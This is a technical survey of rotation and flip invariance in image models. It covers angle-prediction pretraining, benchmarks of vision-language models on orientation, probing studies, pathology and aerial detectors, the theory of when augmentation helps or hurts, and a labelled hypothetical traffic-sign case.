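Angle prediction helped in each case, but less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. It also took more computation, since training processed five times as many images. CSI scored 96.5% on house numbers and 96.3% on scenes. All of these classifiers also used class labels, so the figures don't show how well a detector would work without them.

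### How the collection and the later task affect the result

A rotation angle chosen for one collection of medical images is hard to carry over to another. Saranchuk and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Effect of Rotation Angle in Self-Supervised Pre-training is Dataset-Dependent*, adapted a MoCo v2 network to brain scans, chest X-rays and pictures of polyps in the gut. They rotated 75 images from each collection through a full circle in steps of 1°. At each step, they scored the overlap between the regions that influenced the network and the regions that experts had outlined, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

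For brain scans, the overlap was highest at 90°, 180° and 270°, and lowest halfway between these angles. For polyps, the pattern was reversed. For chest X-rays, the overlap was also lowest at 90°, 180° and 270°, but it peaked at 66° and every 90° after that. The patterns were regular, but the score varied little, from 0.627 to 0.658 for brains and only from 0.470 to 0.476 for lungs.

Saranchuk and Guerzhoy suspected that at some angles the network could use the direction of edges as a shortcut. Their test didn't support this, and they call their results inconclusive. They also acknowledge that the overlap is only an indirect measure of the quality of the features. As they describe the experiment, they trained one network per collection with random rotations and varied the angle afterwards, so the curves may reflect how the network responds to rotated images more than which angle is best for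 pretraining.

The later task also matters. Kanakis, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Learning for Robust and Effective Dense Predictions*, trained networks to estimate the distance to every point in photographs of rooms. The table shows the average error (lower is better) for networks trained with all of the distance labels and with 5% of them.

| Training | All labels | 5% of labels |
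|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with ImageNet labels | 0.622 | 0.887 |
| The same, with angle prediction as a side task | 0.611 | 0.876 |
| Pretraining by angle prediction only | 0.782 | 1.083 |
| Pretraining with MoCo v2 only | 0.589 | 0.876 |

Predicting the angle was a poor substitute for the ImageNet labels, but it helped a little when the network learned to predict distances at the same time. A network can use a lamp or a chair to recognize that a room is upside down without knowing how far away either one is, which may be why it learned so little about distance from the task.

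How developers combine the two tasks also affects the results. Kanakis and colleagues used separate pictures for each task, so the network never had to estimate distances in a rotated room. When Moon and colleagues used the same rotated picture for both recognising the object and identifying the angle, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.01% to 93.38%. Their remedy is to turn only part of the picture. In one version, they divide the picture into quarters, turn one of them, and train the network to identify both the quarter and the angle. Most of the picture stays upright, and a classifier trained on ordinary pictures keeps about 90% of its accuracy on these altered ones, compared with 58% when the whole picture is turned.

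## Whether models can tell that an image has been rotated

Small networks trained to identify quarter turns can do so almost perfectly, as the previous section showed. Vision-language models learn mainly from pictures paired with text, and don't necessarily learn to tell which way up a picture is.

A model can answer many questions about an image without knowing whether the image has been rotated. For example, it can recognise a dog in a sideways photograph. But if a camera used to detect falls in a care home is mounted on its side, a standing person appears horizontal in the picture, and a person lying on the floor may appear upright. To judge whether someone has fallen, the model has to work out how far the picture is turned, or compare the person with the floor and the furniture.

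*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. In one rotated photograph, a father lying on his back seems to be standing, but the couch behind him shows that the picture is on its side. People can see this easily, but Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the rotation.

### Naming one of four angles

RotBench has two sets of photographs, one of 300 and one of 50, with 25 pictures in both. The researchers cropped every photograph to a square, because an oblong frame could reveal a quarter turn. They also removed pictures that look nearly the same at every angle, such as a tabletop seen from directly above. They showed the models each remaining picture rotated 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° counterclockwise, and asked them to choose the angle from four options.

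The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 25.

| Pictures | Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | GPT-4o | 99 | 69 | 93 | 19 |
| 300 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99 | 51 | 5 | 9 |
| 50 | People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| 50 | GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| 50 | o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| 50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| 50 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
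| 50 | Molmo-7B-O | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human scores come from only three people, one of whom had also selected the pictures. But the 50 pictures all have subtle clues, so the scores probably don't overstate how well people do.

A high score on upright pictures doesn't by itself show that a model can detect rotation. Molmo-7B-O, a small open model, got every upright picture right and every rotated picture wrong, as it would if it always answered "0°". Scores on pictures rotated by 180° are more informative, and the stronger models did well on those.

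Models have difficulty mostly with sideways pictures. If a model could detect that a picture was sideways but picked the direction at random, its scores at 90° and 270° would add up to about 100%. GPT-4o's scores add up to 88% and GPT-5's to 100%.

To test direction separately, Niu and colleagues told models that a picture was on its side and asked only which way it had been turned. GPT-4o answered "counterclockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned that way, and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise. It was evidently guessing, with a strong preference for one answer. GPT-5 was right for 78 of 100 pictures, much better than its 50% average on sideways pictures in the four-way test. Its other errors in that test came from confusing sideways pictures with upright or upside-down ones, so guessing the direction can't fully explain GPT-5's mistakes.

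Angles between the quarter turns are even harder to identify. On pictures turned by a random whole number of degrees, GPT-4o's answers were off by 61° on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 89°. Random guesses would be off by 90°.

The newest models in this test date from 2025, so the scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

### Aids, voting and fine-tuning

Niu and colleagues gave the models extra information about each picture, including captions, object positions, depth maps and outlines, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. None of this helped consistently. With all the aids together, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 19% to 36% on images rotated 270° but fell from 69% to 46% on images rotated 90°.

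One aid was a scene graph, a list of relations such as "man above horse". After a counterclockwise quarter turn, this becomes "man left of horse", so the list should help a model identify the angle. GPT-4o wrote the lists and was instructed to describe each picture literally. About a third of the relations it listed for upright pictures reappeared when the pictures were on their side, compared with 16% when they were upside down. Some relations, such as "behind", don't change when a picture is rotated, but the difference suggests that GPT-4o often described sideways pictures as if they were upright, so the lists contained the same error they were meant to correct.

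Showing all four rotated versions in one image helped only models that reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 71% accuracy at 90° and 74% at 270° when the prompt also included instructions to start from the most familiar version and calculate the angle from there.

A vote helped weaker models more. The program turns the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model about each version separately, and subtracts the extra turn from each answer. Suppose the picture is at 270° and the model mistakes 270° for 90° but gets the other angles right:

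| Extra turn | True angle now | Model's answer | Answer minus extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

Three of the four votes are for 270°, so the result is correct even though the model's first answer was wrong. On the 50-picture set, voting raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from about 65% to 85%, and its accuracy at 270° from 21% to 86%.

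The program gives the model the same four versions of a picture whatever its original angle, so accuracy should be about the same at every angle. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 52% and 56% at all four. Voting can't make up for a model's inability to recognize rotation. If a model always answers "0°", its four votes go to four different angles and none wins. The method also takes four runs per picture and works only if the possible angles are known.

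Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, and its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from 5% to about 80%. For pictures rotated 90° or 270°, accuracy at one angle repeatedly improved as accuracy at the other got worse. They trained only a small number of added weights, so more extensive training might fix this. In *SSL-R1*, Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model to predict rotations, and its average score on 13 other visual tests rose from 54.9% to 56.7%.

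### Predicting what a rotation would show

Someone who sees the number 69 on a card can work out that it will still read 69 after a half turn. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested whether models can make such predictions. Their benchmark, RotOutBench, includes 342 short strings made of the characters b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. A half turn reverses the order of the characters and replaces each one with its rotated form, ρ:

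$$\mathrm{rot}(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)=\rho(c_n)\cdots\rho(c_2)\,\rho(c_1)$$

Here ρ exchanges b with q, d with p, and 6 with 9, so "6dq9" becomes "6bp9".

Each model had to read an image of the original string, read an image of the rotated string, and predict the rotated string from the original image. In a separate test, six of the nine models had to make the same prediction from typed text. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four models that took both tests.

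| Model | Reads original | Reads rotated | Predicts from image | Predicts from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 | 3.2 |

Even 2% accuracy may not indicate skill, because six of the two-character strings, such as 69, read the same after a half turn. A model that copied every string would be right at least 1.8% of the time.

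The models scored high on reading rotated strings, so they could read the correct answer when they saw it, and poor character recognition doesn't explain their poor predictions. The image format doesn't explain them either, because predictions from typed text were just as bad. The high scores aren't evidence that the models can read upside-down text, because a rotated string of these six characters looks like an ordinary upright one.

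Even when the researchers stated the rule in the prompt, the best score was only 3.2%. But they also told the models to reply with the string alone, so the models couldn't write out the steps. All nine were also fairly small open models. A larger model that can reason before it answers might do much better, since the rule is simple.

RotOutBench also has 68 pairs of pictures whose meaning changes after a half turn. Predictions were better on these pairs, with the best model scoring 26.5%, but the same model scored 57.4% when given the rotated picture.

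### Detecting a change of pose but not its size

In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for changes of pose. Their benchmark, OR-Bench, uses photographs of 73 objects on a turntable, taken every 5° of rotation. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
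| Was the turn below, equal to or above 90°? | 40.3 | 37.0 | 93.3 |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1 | 40.7 | 88.9 |
| Which of nine angles was it? | 34.6 | 24.7 | 56.5 |
| Which view would a given turn produce? | 37.5 | 32.8 | 87.2 |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time on the second and third questions, so even GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did little better than chance on the second. The first question is much easier because a model may only need to detect that the two photographs differ.

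People also found exact angles hard, but their mistakes were usually close, such as 45° instead of 30°. The three open models examined most closely chose 0°, 90° or 180° in 91.8% to 99.6% of cases. Without any pictures, they chose these angles at least 97.5% of the time, so the preference seems to come largely from language. Rounding to the nearest of these angles would turn 30° into 0°, but the models' most common answer was 90°, so they weren't rounding.

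### Information that does not reach the answer

A model could fail at these tasks because its vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, discards the orientation, or because the encoder preserves it but the rest of the model fails to use it. Researchers can investigate this with a linear probe, which predicts the angle from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model without changing the model.

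In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) trained probes on the encoders of four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each picture, one probe predicted the sine of the rotation angle and another predicted the cosine. Together they were wrong by less than 3° on average, although the models couldn't name the angles. The information was spread over tens of thousands of numbers, which might make it hard for the models to use.

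This shows that the encoder's output changes regularly with the angle, but not that the encoder represents "upright" in general. Gopinath and colleagues rotated each picture in steps of 1° and used 80% of the versions for training. Most of the test versions were therefore within 1° of a training version of the same picture, whereas a new photograph would have no rotated versions in the training data.

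The probes in OR-Bench faced a harder test because they were tested on objects they hadn't seen in training. Wang, Cai and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Probes at the point where the model produces its answer scored between 15 and 32 at telling small, medium and large turns apart, which was 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers. For exact angles, the probes scored 13 to 16, less than 1.5 points above the models. The models therefore contained useful information about the rough size of a turn that they didn't use in their answers, but little unused information about the exact angle.

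The researchers then used a small decoder, trained on other collections of objects, to read the rough size of the rotation from the model's vision encoder and add it to the prompt as text. Qwen3-VL-8B's average over all eight OR-Bench tasks rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, above GPT-5.4's 54.4%. With descriptions taken from the wrong examples, it fell to 44.4%, so the improvement depended on the text's content. Unlike the original model, the decoder had been trained on labelled angles, but fine-tuning the model on similar data raised its average to only 51.2%.

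Information about orientation can also become hard to read at an earlier stage in the model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that in one model, Ovis2.5, probes for the orientation of a bicycle 5 or 10 metres away worked well in the vision encoder but poorly in the layers that process language.

For RotOutBench, Wang, Liu and colleagues examined the internal state of Qwen3.5-VL-9B as it tried to predict a rotated string. This state was closest to the one the model had when it read an image of the rotated string after a prompt that also mentioned rotation. In the last layers, however, the model favoured the original string. The similarity is weaker evidence than the probes provide, because the shared mention of rotation could account for some of it.

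### Mirrored pictures and captions

Flips are often hard for both people and networks to detect unless the picture contains text or some other detail that looks wrong in reverse. If a model fails to detect that a landscape has been mirrored, a person might miss it too.

Few studies have asked vision-language models directly whether a photograph is mirrored. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation that found a large gap between people and two similar networks, CLIP and SigLIP, in understanding changes such as rotations and flips.

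Models can also answer questions about left and right without noticing a flip. Several models tell left from right mostly by the column numbers that the vision encoder gives to image patches. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports that removing these numbers lowered accuracy on left-right questions to near chance, while reversing the separate position numbers in the language part of the model changed at most 2.8% of the answers. If a cup is in the left half of a mirrored photograph, its column numbers correctly place it on the left but don't show that the photograph is mirrored.

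Training can reward a vision-language model for ignoring flips, as it does with SimCLR. In one puzzle that Xie and colleagues used, the model must find two views of the same photograph among several pictures, and the program randomly flips some of the views.

Flips do more damage when the training data include captions. "A dog on a sofa" is still true after a left-right flip, but "a dog to the left of a sofa" becomes false. Suppose a share a of the captions that mention a side are correct, and the program flips each picture with a probability of one half but leaves the captions alone. The share of correct captions is then

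$$\tfrac12a+\tfrac12(1-a)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever a was. The words "left" and "right" no longer carry any information about position, so a model can't learn their meaning from these captions. The same thing happened to the video network that learned from flipped clips with their original labels.

Swapping "left" and "right" in the caption of a flipped picture usually keeps the caption correct, but not when the words don't refer to a side, as in the earlier question about the right bus. A caption that quotes a shop sign is also a problem, because flipping the picture turns the sign into mirror writing. It is safest not to flip a picture whose caption mentions a side or quotes text.

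### Mental rotation in people

In psychology, mental rotation means imagining an object as it turns. In an experiment published in 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of block figures and asked whether the figures were the same or mirror images. People took longer to answer as the angle between the figures increased. According to *11Plus-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on such research, these experiments and later ones by Cooper treat mental rotation as turning the figure continuously in the mind.

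The mirror images are important to the design because a figure and its mirror image have the same number of blocks, so counting can't tell them apart, and no rotation makes them match. RotBench doesn't require this kind of comparison, because a viewer can recognise a sideways photograph from a single clue, such as a couch standing on end. High human scores on RotBench therefore don't show that people rotated the pictures in their minds. The OR-Bench question about the view after a given turn is closer to mental rotation. People scored 87.2% on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.5%.

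Models do better with flat figures than with three-dimensional ones. In *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), where guessing would give 25%, the reasoning model o1 scored 72.5% on the easiest flat rotations and 52.5% on harder ones. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% on flat rotations but 28.8% on rotations in three dimensions, hardly better than guessing.

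More recent results are still low. In *Spatial-IQ* (July 2026), scores on a mental rotation task with 90° turns ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. These benchmarks use tasks that are too different to show whether models have improved since 2025.

*Spatial-IQ* also compared success at 90° with success at 180° in the same scene. The correlation was 0.39 for people, but only about 0.2 for most of the leading models and 0.07 for Kimi. People who succeeded at one angle were more likely to succeed at the other, as we would expect if both answers came from the same ability. This link was weaker for the models.

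## Measuring whether invariance helps or harms on a given task

Tissue on a microscope slide has no correct orientation, so a pathologist can view it at any angle and reach the same diagnosis. If rotation invariance helps a model on any task, it should help with diagnosis from these slides.

### Microscope slides

*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* tests how well networks detect whether a small patch of lymph node contains tumour. The four networks in the table have roughly the same number of weights.

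| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on quarter turns and flips | 88.1% |
| Quarter turns built in | 89.0% |
| Quarter turns and flips built in | 89.8% |

Building in the symmetry helped more than augmentation did. When trained on all the slides, the network with built-in symmetry scored 84.0 at locating tumours on whole slides, and an ordinary network with augmentation scored 81.7. With an eighth of the training slides, they scored 60.7 and 55.4. Built-in symmetry may help most when data are scarce, but the uncertainty ranges of the two networks' scores overlap widely.

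In *Equi-ViT*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) also wanted stability at angles between the quarter turns. They gave a vision transformer filters made of concentric rings, which look the same at every angle, and tested it on patches of bowel tissue rotated in steps of 10°. An ordinary transformer's accuracy fell from 88.2% without rotation to an average of 83.1% across the angles, while theirs fell only from 87.0% to 86.8%. They didn't train either transformer on rotated copies, so we can't tell from this test whether the new filters beat augmentation. A small convolutional network with ring filters did better than both, with 95.6% accuracy without rotation and an average of 95.2% across the angles.

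### Whether large pathology models are invariant

Many pathology researchers now use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on millions of unlabelled patches.

Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, tested twelve pathology models on patches of kidney tumours, rotated in steps of 15°. They found the ten patches with the most similar representations to each patch before and after it was rotated. On average, 85% of these neighbours stayed the same for PathDino, the most stable model, but 53% for Virchow. Models that had seen rotated patches in training were significantly more stable. *HistoFID* (2026) compared the representations of a patch before and after a quarter turn. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the direction doesn't change, ranged from 0.98 for CONCH to 0.72 for Phikon-v2.

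In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) asked whether such differences affect the predictions. They averaged each model's scores over the eight versions of a patch, which would change nothing if the model were invariant. The table compares nine pathology models with six models trained on ordinary photographs, with results averaged over four collections of patches.

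| Measurement | Pathology models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by averaging | 0.30 points | 1.28 points |
| Predictions that averaging left unchanged | 97.0% | 91.2% |
| Similarity of the eight representations | 0.953 | 0.942 |

The pathology models' predictions were more stable, although their representations moved about as much as those of the general models. The explanation is how far the patches are from the boundary between two classes. Let m be a patch's distance from this boundary, and let s be the standard deviation of its eight versions in the direction that crosses the boundary. The prediction is at risk when the ratio

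$$r=\frac{m}{s}$$

is between −1 and 1. Suppose s is 0.2 for two patches. If one is 1.5 from the boundary, r is 7.5 and a rotation is very unlikely to change its label. If the other is 0.1 from the boundary, r is 0.5 and its label may well change. On the hardest collection, which has 31 classes, 9.9% of patches were at risk with the pathology models and 33.9% with the general ones.

Given one patch whose label changed and one whose label didn't, this ratio ranked the two correctly about 95% of the time. Representation similarity did so only 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Developers who want stable predictions should therefore test the predictions themselves, because a model's representations can shift a lot without changing any labels.

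Averaging takes eight runs per patch, a lot for a gain of 0.3 percentage points. On the hardest collection, averaging only the 21% of patches with the most uncertain predictions kept about 85% of the gain. When Chen, Foit and colleagues combined thousands of patches into a result for a whole slide, averaging made no measurable difference. Colour mattered much more, and the pathology models lost 7.2 points without a step that evens out differences in the dye.

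### Aerial images

A ship or a parked car can face in any direction in an aerial image. In *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that detectors for these images draw tilted boxes, which have an angle as well as a position, width and height. The angle must change when the image rotates.

Not all models for aerial images learn to ignore rotation from their data. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models recognise types of places. On rotated images, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 85.5% for SatMAE++, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and from 75.8% to 66.2% for Scale-MAE, a similar model. The large version of GeoRSCLIP, trained on captioned images, fell only from 97.4% to 97.2%. The effect of rotation also depends on the dataset. *GMR-Conv* (2025) reports that networks' accuracy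 varied less with the angle of rotation on two aerial datasets than on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright.

Even aerial images don't show every direction equally often. In *SatDepth* (2025), networks had to find matching points in pairs of satellite images. Training on rotated images gave the best results in every test area except Jacksonville. The researchers explain that the networks trained without rotations had adapted to the satellite directions in the Jacksonville training images. This helped them there, but it wouldn't help if a satellite passed over in a new direction.

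### Why a safe rotation can still lower accuracy

Suppose a neural network has to separate photographs of candles from photographs of pencils. All the candles stand upright and all the pencils lie flat. Rotating a picture never changes its true label, but 10% of the pictures are so blurred that only a long, thin shape is visible. The network can still classify these correctly from their orientation. If we train it on randomly rotated copies, it can't use the orientation and will guess wrong on half of the blurred pictures, so its accuracy will be at most about 95% instead of 100%.

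Something similar may happen with real photographs. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 100 ImageNet classes, training an ordinary network on rotations of up to 180° either way lowered its accuracy on upright pictures from 87.96% to 86.50%. A version with rotation equivariance built in stayed at about 88.5% regardless of the range of training angles, so the loss depends on the network as well as on the pictures.

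*To Augment or Not to Augment?* calls uneven orientations distributional symmetry breaking. For some image x and some rotation g, the true label stays the same but the probabilities differ:

$$f(gx)=f(x),\qquad p(gx)\neq p(x)$$

An extrinsic symmetry, where p(gx) is zero, is the extreme case.

### A test for uneven orientations

The same paper describes a test that needs no labels and works much like Lin and colleagues' flip experiment. The test splits a collection of images in half at random, rotates each image in one half by a random angle, and trains a small network to tell the two halves apart. The network's accuracy on new images measures how much the collection breaks rotational symmetry.

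Suppose an image has k different versions, which occur with probabilities θ₁ to θ_k. By the same reasoning as for flips, the network's highest possible accuracy is

$$1-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\min\Big(\frac1k,\ \theta_i\Big).$$

With quarter turns, k is 4. If every image is upright, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5% (1 − ½ × 0.25), because a quarter of the random turns are by 0° and leave the image upright. If 70% of images are upright and 10% are at each of the other angles, the maximum is 72.5%, and if all four angles are equally common, it is 50%.

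The researchers applied the test to handwritten digits, using quarter turns, and to 3D shapes and molecules, using changes of pose. The shapes, such as furniture, came from ModelNet40, and the molecules came from two collections, QM9 and QM7b. The table shows how well networks did on test examples in their original orientation.

| Data and task | Accuracy of the test | Trained without rotations | Trained with rotations |
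|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, accuracy | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40 shapes, accuracy | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% |
| QM9 dipole moment, error | 98.3% | 0.275 | 0.245 |
| QM7b dipole moment, error | 89.7% | 0.100 | 0.052 |

Although all four collections have very uneven orientations, adding rotations during training lowered accuracy on the digits and shapes but reduced the error on the molecules. The test can therefore show only that augmentation might do harm.

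The paper adds a measure of whether orientation is useful for the task. A network with random weights assigns each example an orientation, and another network predicts the label from that orientation alone. The paper then repeats this procedure with every example rotated at random and compares the two results. For ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5% with the original orientations and 8.9% with random ones, a ratio of 1.4. For the QM9 dipole moment, the ratio was only 1.02, so orientation was almost useless for predicting the label.

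To test the measure, the researchers rotated the QM7b molecules so that their dipole moments all pointed along the same axis. The ratio rose to about 3.5, and a network without built-in symmetry did better than an equivariant one. Nobody has yet established a ratio above which augmentation is likely to do harm.

It is still odd that rotations helped with molecules that nearly always come in the same orientation. The researchers suggest this is because a small group of atoms can appear at many angles even if the whole molecule doesn't, and a network that recognises the group at every angle has less to learn. When they repeated the test on small pieces of QM9 molecules, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

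All of these comparisons used examples in their original orientation. On randomly turned digits, the network trained without rotations was 40.7% accurate, while the one trained with them stayed at 97.6%. If digits may appear at any quarter turn and the answer should stay the same, this gain far outweighs the 1.2 points lost on upright digits.

### When augmentation must help, and when it can hurt

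The paper also proves that augmentation always helps in one simple setting, even if some orientations are more common than others. Suppose a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of a picture's features. One feature is the picture's average brightness, which doesn't change under a half turn. Another is the difference in brightness between the top and bottom halves, which changes sign. If the correct answer never depends on orientation, the second feature's true weight is zero.

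Without augmentation, the model estimates that weight from noisy data and usually gets a value somewhat different from zero. If it is trained on every picture in both orientations with the same label, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the estimate is exactly zero. Each estimated weight adds some error, and augmentation leaves fewer weights to estimate.

For n training examples, d features and noise with variance σ², the expected error on new examples, apart from their own noise, is

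$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ without augmentation and }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d_0}{n-d_0-1}\ \text{ with it},$$

where d₀ is the number of features that don't change. With 101 examples, 20 features and 5 that don't change, the error falls from 20σ²/80, or 0.25σ², to 5σ²/95, or about 0.05σ². The proof assumes normally distributed features, none of which is an exact combination of the others. It also requires n to be greater than d + 1, and nothing in the training may push the weights towards zero.

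Averaging predictions after ordinary training has no such guarantee. Suppose bright pictures in the collection nearly always have a bright sky at the top, so the two features are almost equal. If the correct answer is the average brightness, weights of 4 and −3 give nearly correct predictions, since 4 − 3 = 1. But if we average the predictions for a picture and its half-turned copy, the second feature cancels and the result is four times too large. The earlier guarantee for averaging required all versions of a picture to be equally likely, which isn't true of this collection.

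Neural networks usually have more weights than training examples, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The paper studies a simplified linear model with more features than examples, in which some features that don't change under rotation are closely linked to others that do. The features that change provide extra evidence, but augmentation prevents the model from using them. If the link is strong enough and there are fewer linked pairs than training examples, augmentation increases the expected error.

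In linear models, augmentation can do harm even if all orientations are equally common. If it leaves about as many usable features as there are examples, the model has just enough freedom to fit all the noise in the training data, and its error on new examples becomes very large. Because these results are for linear models, they show what can go wrong but don't predict how a particular image classifier will behave.

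### Losses in single classes

Augmentation can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on a few classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues investigated earlier reports that strong augmentation lowers accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by up to 20% compared with milder settings.

The augmentation was random cropping, which cuts out part of a picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The researchers also tried colour changes, random mixtures of standard changes, and mixup, which blends two pictures. They didn't test rotation separately, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

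The labeling problem found with cropping could also occur with rotation. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Similarly, an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so if it keeps the label "6", the network learns to call 9s 6s.

Much of the reported loss came from ambiguous labels. For example, ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", and strong cropping made networks predict the second more often. Accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell by 5 percentage points with the original labels, but by only 1 point when the researchers accepted every label that people had judged correct for a picture. With the improved labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, down from 83, and none lost more than 11. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by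 2 points, and some of the smaller losses may be due to chance.

The table shows what happened when developers varied the cropping by class. The figures are accuracies in per cent with the original labels.

| Training | All classes | 50 worst-affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild crops for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| No random crops for classes that had lost accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
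| Milder crops for 50 classes that the network named too often | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

Leaving the worst-affected classes uncropped, the obvious remedy, made matters worse (third row). If the network mislabels wheels because it was trained on cropped cars, leaving the wheels uncropped doesn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore reduced the cropping for classes like "car", which the network wrongly assigned to too many other pictures. This recovered 2.4 points on the worst-affected classes, a little under half of the gap between strong and mild crops, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. They appear to have chosen the 50 classes using the same images they used for testing, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

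Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, found a similar pattern with mixup on CIFAR-100. In one network, 76 classes improved and 24 got worse, with accuracy on dolphins falling 6.7 points. Leaving about 40% of the training pictures unmixed reduced the number of classes that got worse to 18 and slightly raised overall accuracy. Developers who train with rotations could likewise try leaving some pictures upright.

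### Working through a traffic-sign dataset

Suppose a developer has images of European traffic signs cropped from dashboard-camera photographs and wants to know which rotations and flips to use in training. The measurements in this example are invented.

Three of the signs are blue discs with a white arrow. The arrow points right for "turn right", diagonally down to the right for "keep right", and up for "ahead only". The table shows which sign each drawing matches after a change, with a dash if it matches none.

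| Sign | Clockwise by 45° | Clockwise by 90° | Half turn | Left-right flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | keep right | – | turn left | turn left |
| Keep right | – | keep left | – | keep left |
| Ahead only | – | turn right | – | ahead only |
| Priority road (yellow diamond) | – | priority road | priority road | priority road |
| No entry (white bar on red) | – | – | no entry | no entry |
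| Speed limit 60 | – | – | – | – |

The developer should check this by having several people label both altered and unaltered photographs, because real photographs are less clear than drawings. People can also answer "not a sign" or "can't tell". The developer could accept a label if at least 70% of them agree, the threshold that Tramèr and colleagues used for altered digits.

The question people are asked also matters. If the camera rolls by 45°, a "turn right" sign looks like "keep right" in the cropped picture, but drivers must still turn right. People who see the whole street can work this out, but neither people nor the network can do so from the crop alone. If cameras do roll that far, the program should level the picture before cropping the sign.

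**Are the orientations uneven?** The developer trains a small network to tell original signs from copies with random quarter turns. If it is 87% accurate, close to the ceiling of 87.5%, then nearly all the signs are upright, and training on large rotations would prepare the classifier for pictures it will rarely receive.

For smaller angles, blur and missing corners could reveal which images were rotated. The developer can blur the originals too by shifting them half a pixel, and can black out everything outside a central disc in both the originals and the rotated copies.

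The developer should then check whether the tilt alone helps to predict the class. For example, portable signs at roadworks may lean more than permanent ones, and most of them may be "keep right" signs. Training on rotated copies would make this clue less useful. That would hurt if the clue is reliable, but help if the classifier will also be used in places where portable signs stand straight.

To see which classes gain and which lose from training with rotations, the developer trains one network without them and another with rotations of up to 45° either way, then tests both on 200 photographs per class. The training data contain four times as many "turn right" signs as "keep right" signs.

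| Sign | Without rotations | Up to 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 93% | 95% |
| Keep right | 94% | 85% |
| Ahead only | 95% | 96% |
| Priority road | 95% | 97% |
| No entry | 94% | 97% |
| Speed limit 60 | 86% | 93% |
| Average | 92.8% | 93.8% |

Average accuracy rises by one point, but accuracy on "keep right" falls by nine. With 200 photographs, chance can easily move an accuracy of 90% by 2 points, so the other small gains may be due to chance, but a nine-point fall is too large to dismiss. Most of the misclassified "keep right" signs were labelled "turn right". The developer should narrow the rotation range for "turn right" as well, because the network confuses its rotated copies with real "keep right" signs.

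**How far can each sign turn?** The arrows of "turn right" and "keep right" are 45° apart. If real signs already lean by up to 5° either way, and training adds up to α degrees, the two ranges meet when

$$2\,(5^\circ+\alpha)=45^\circ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=17.5^\circ.$$

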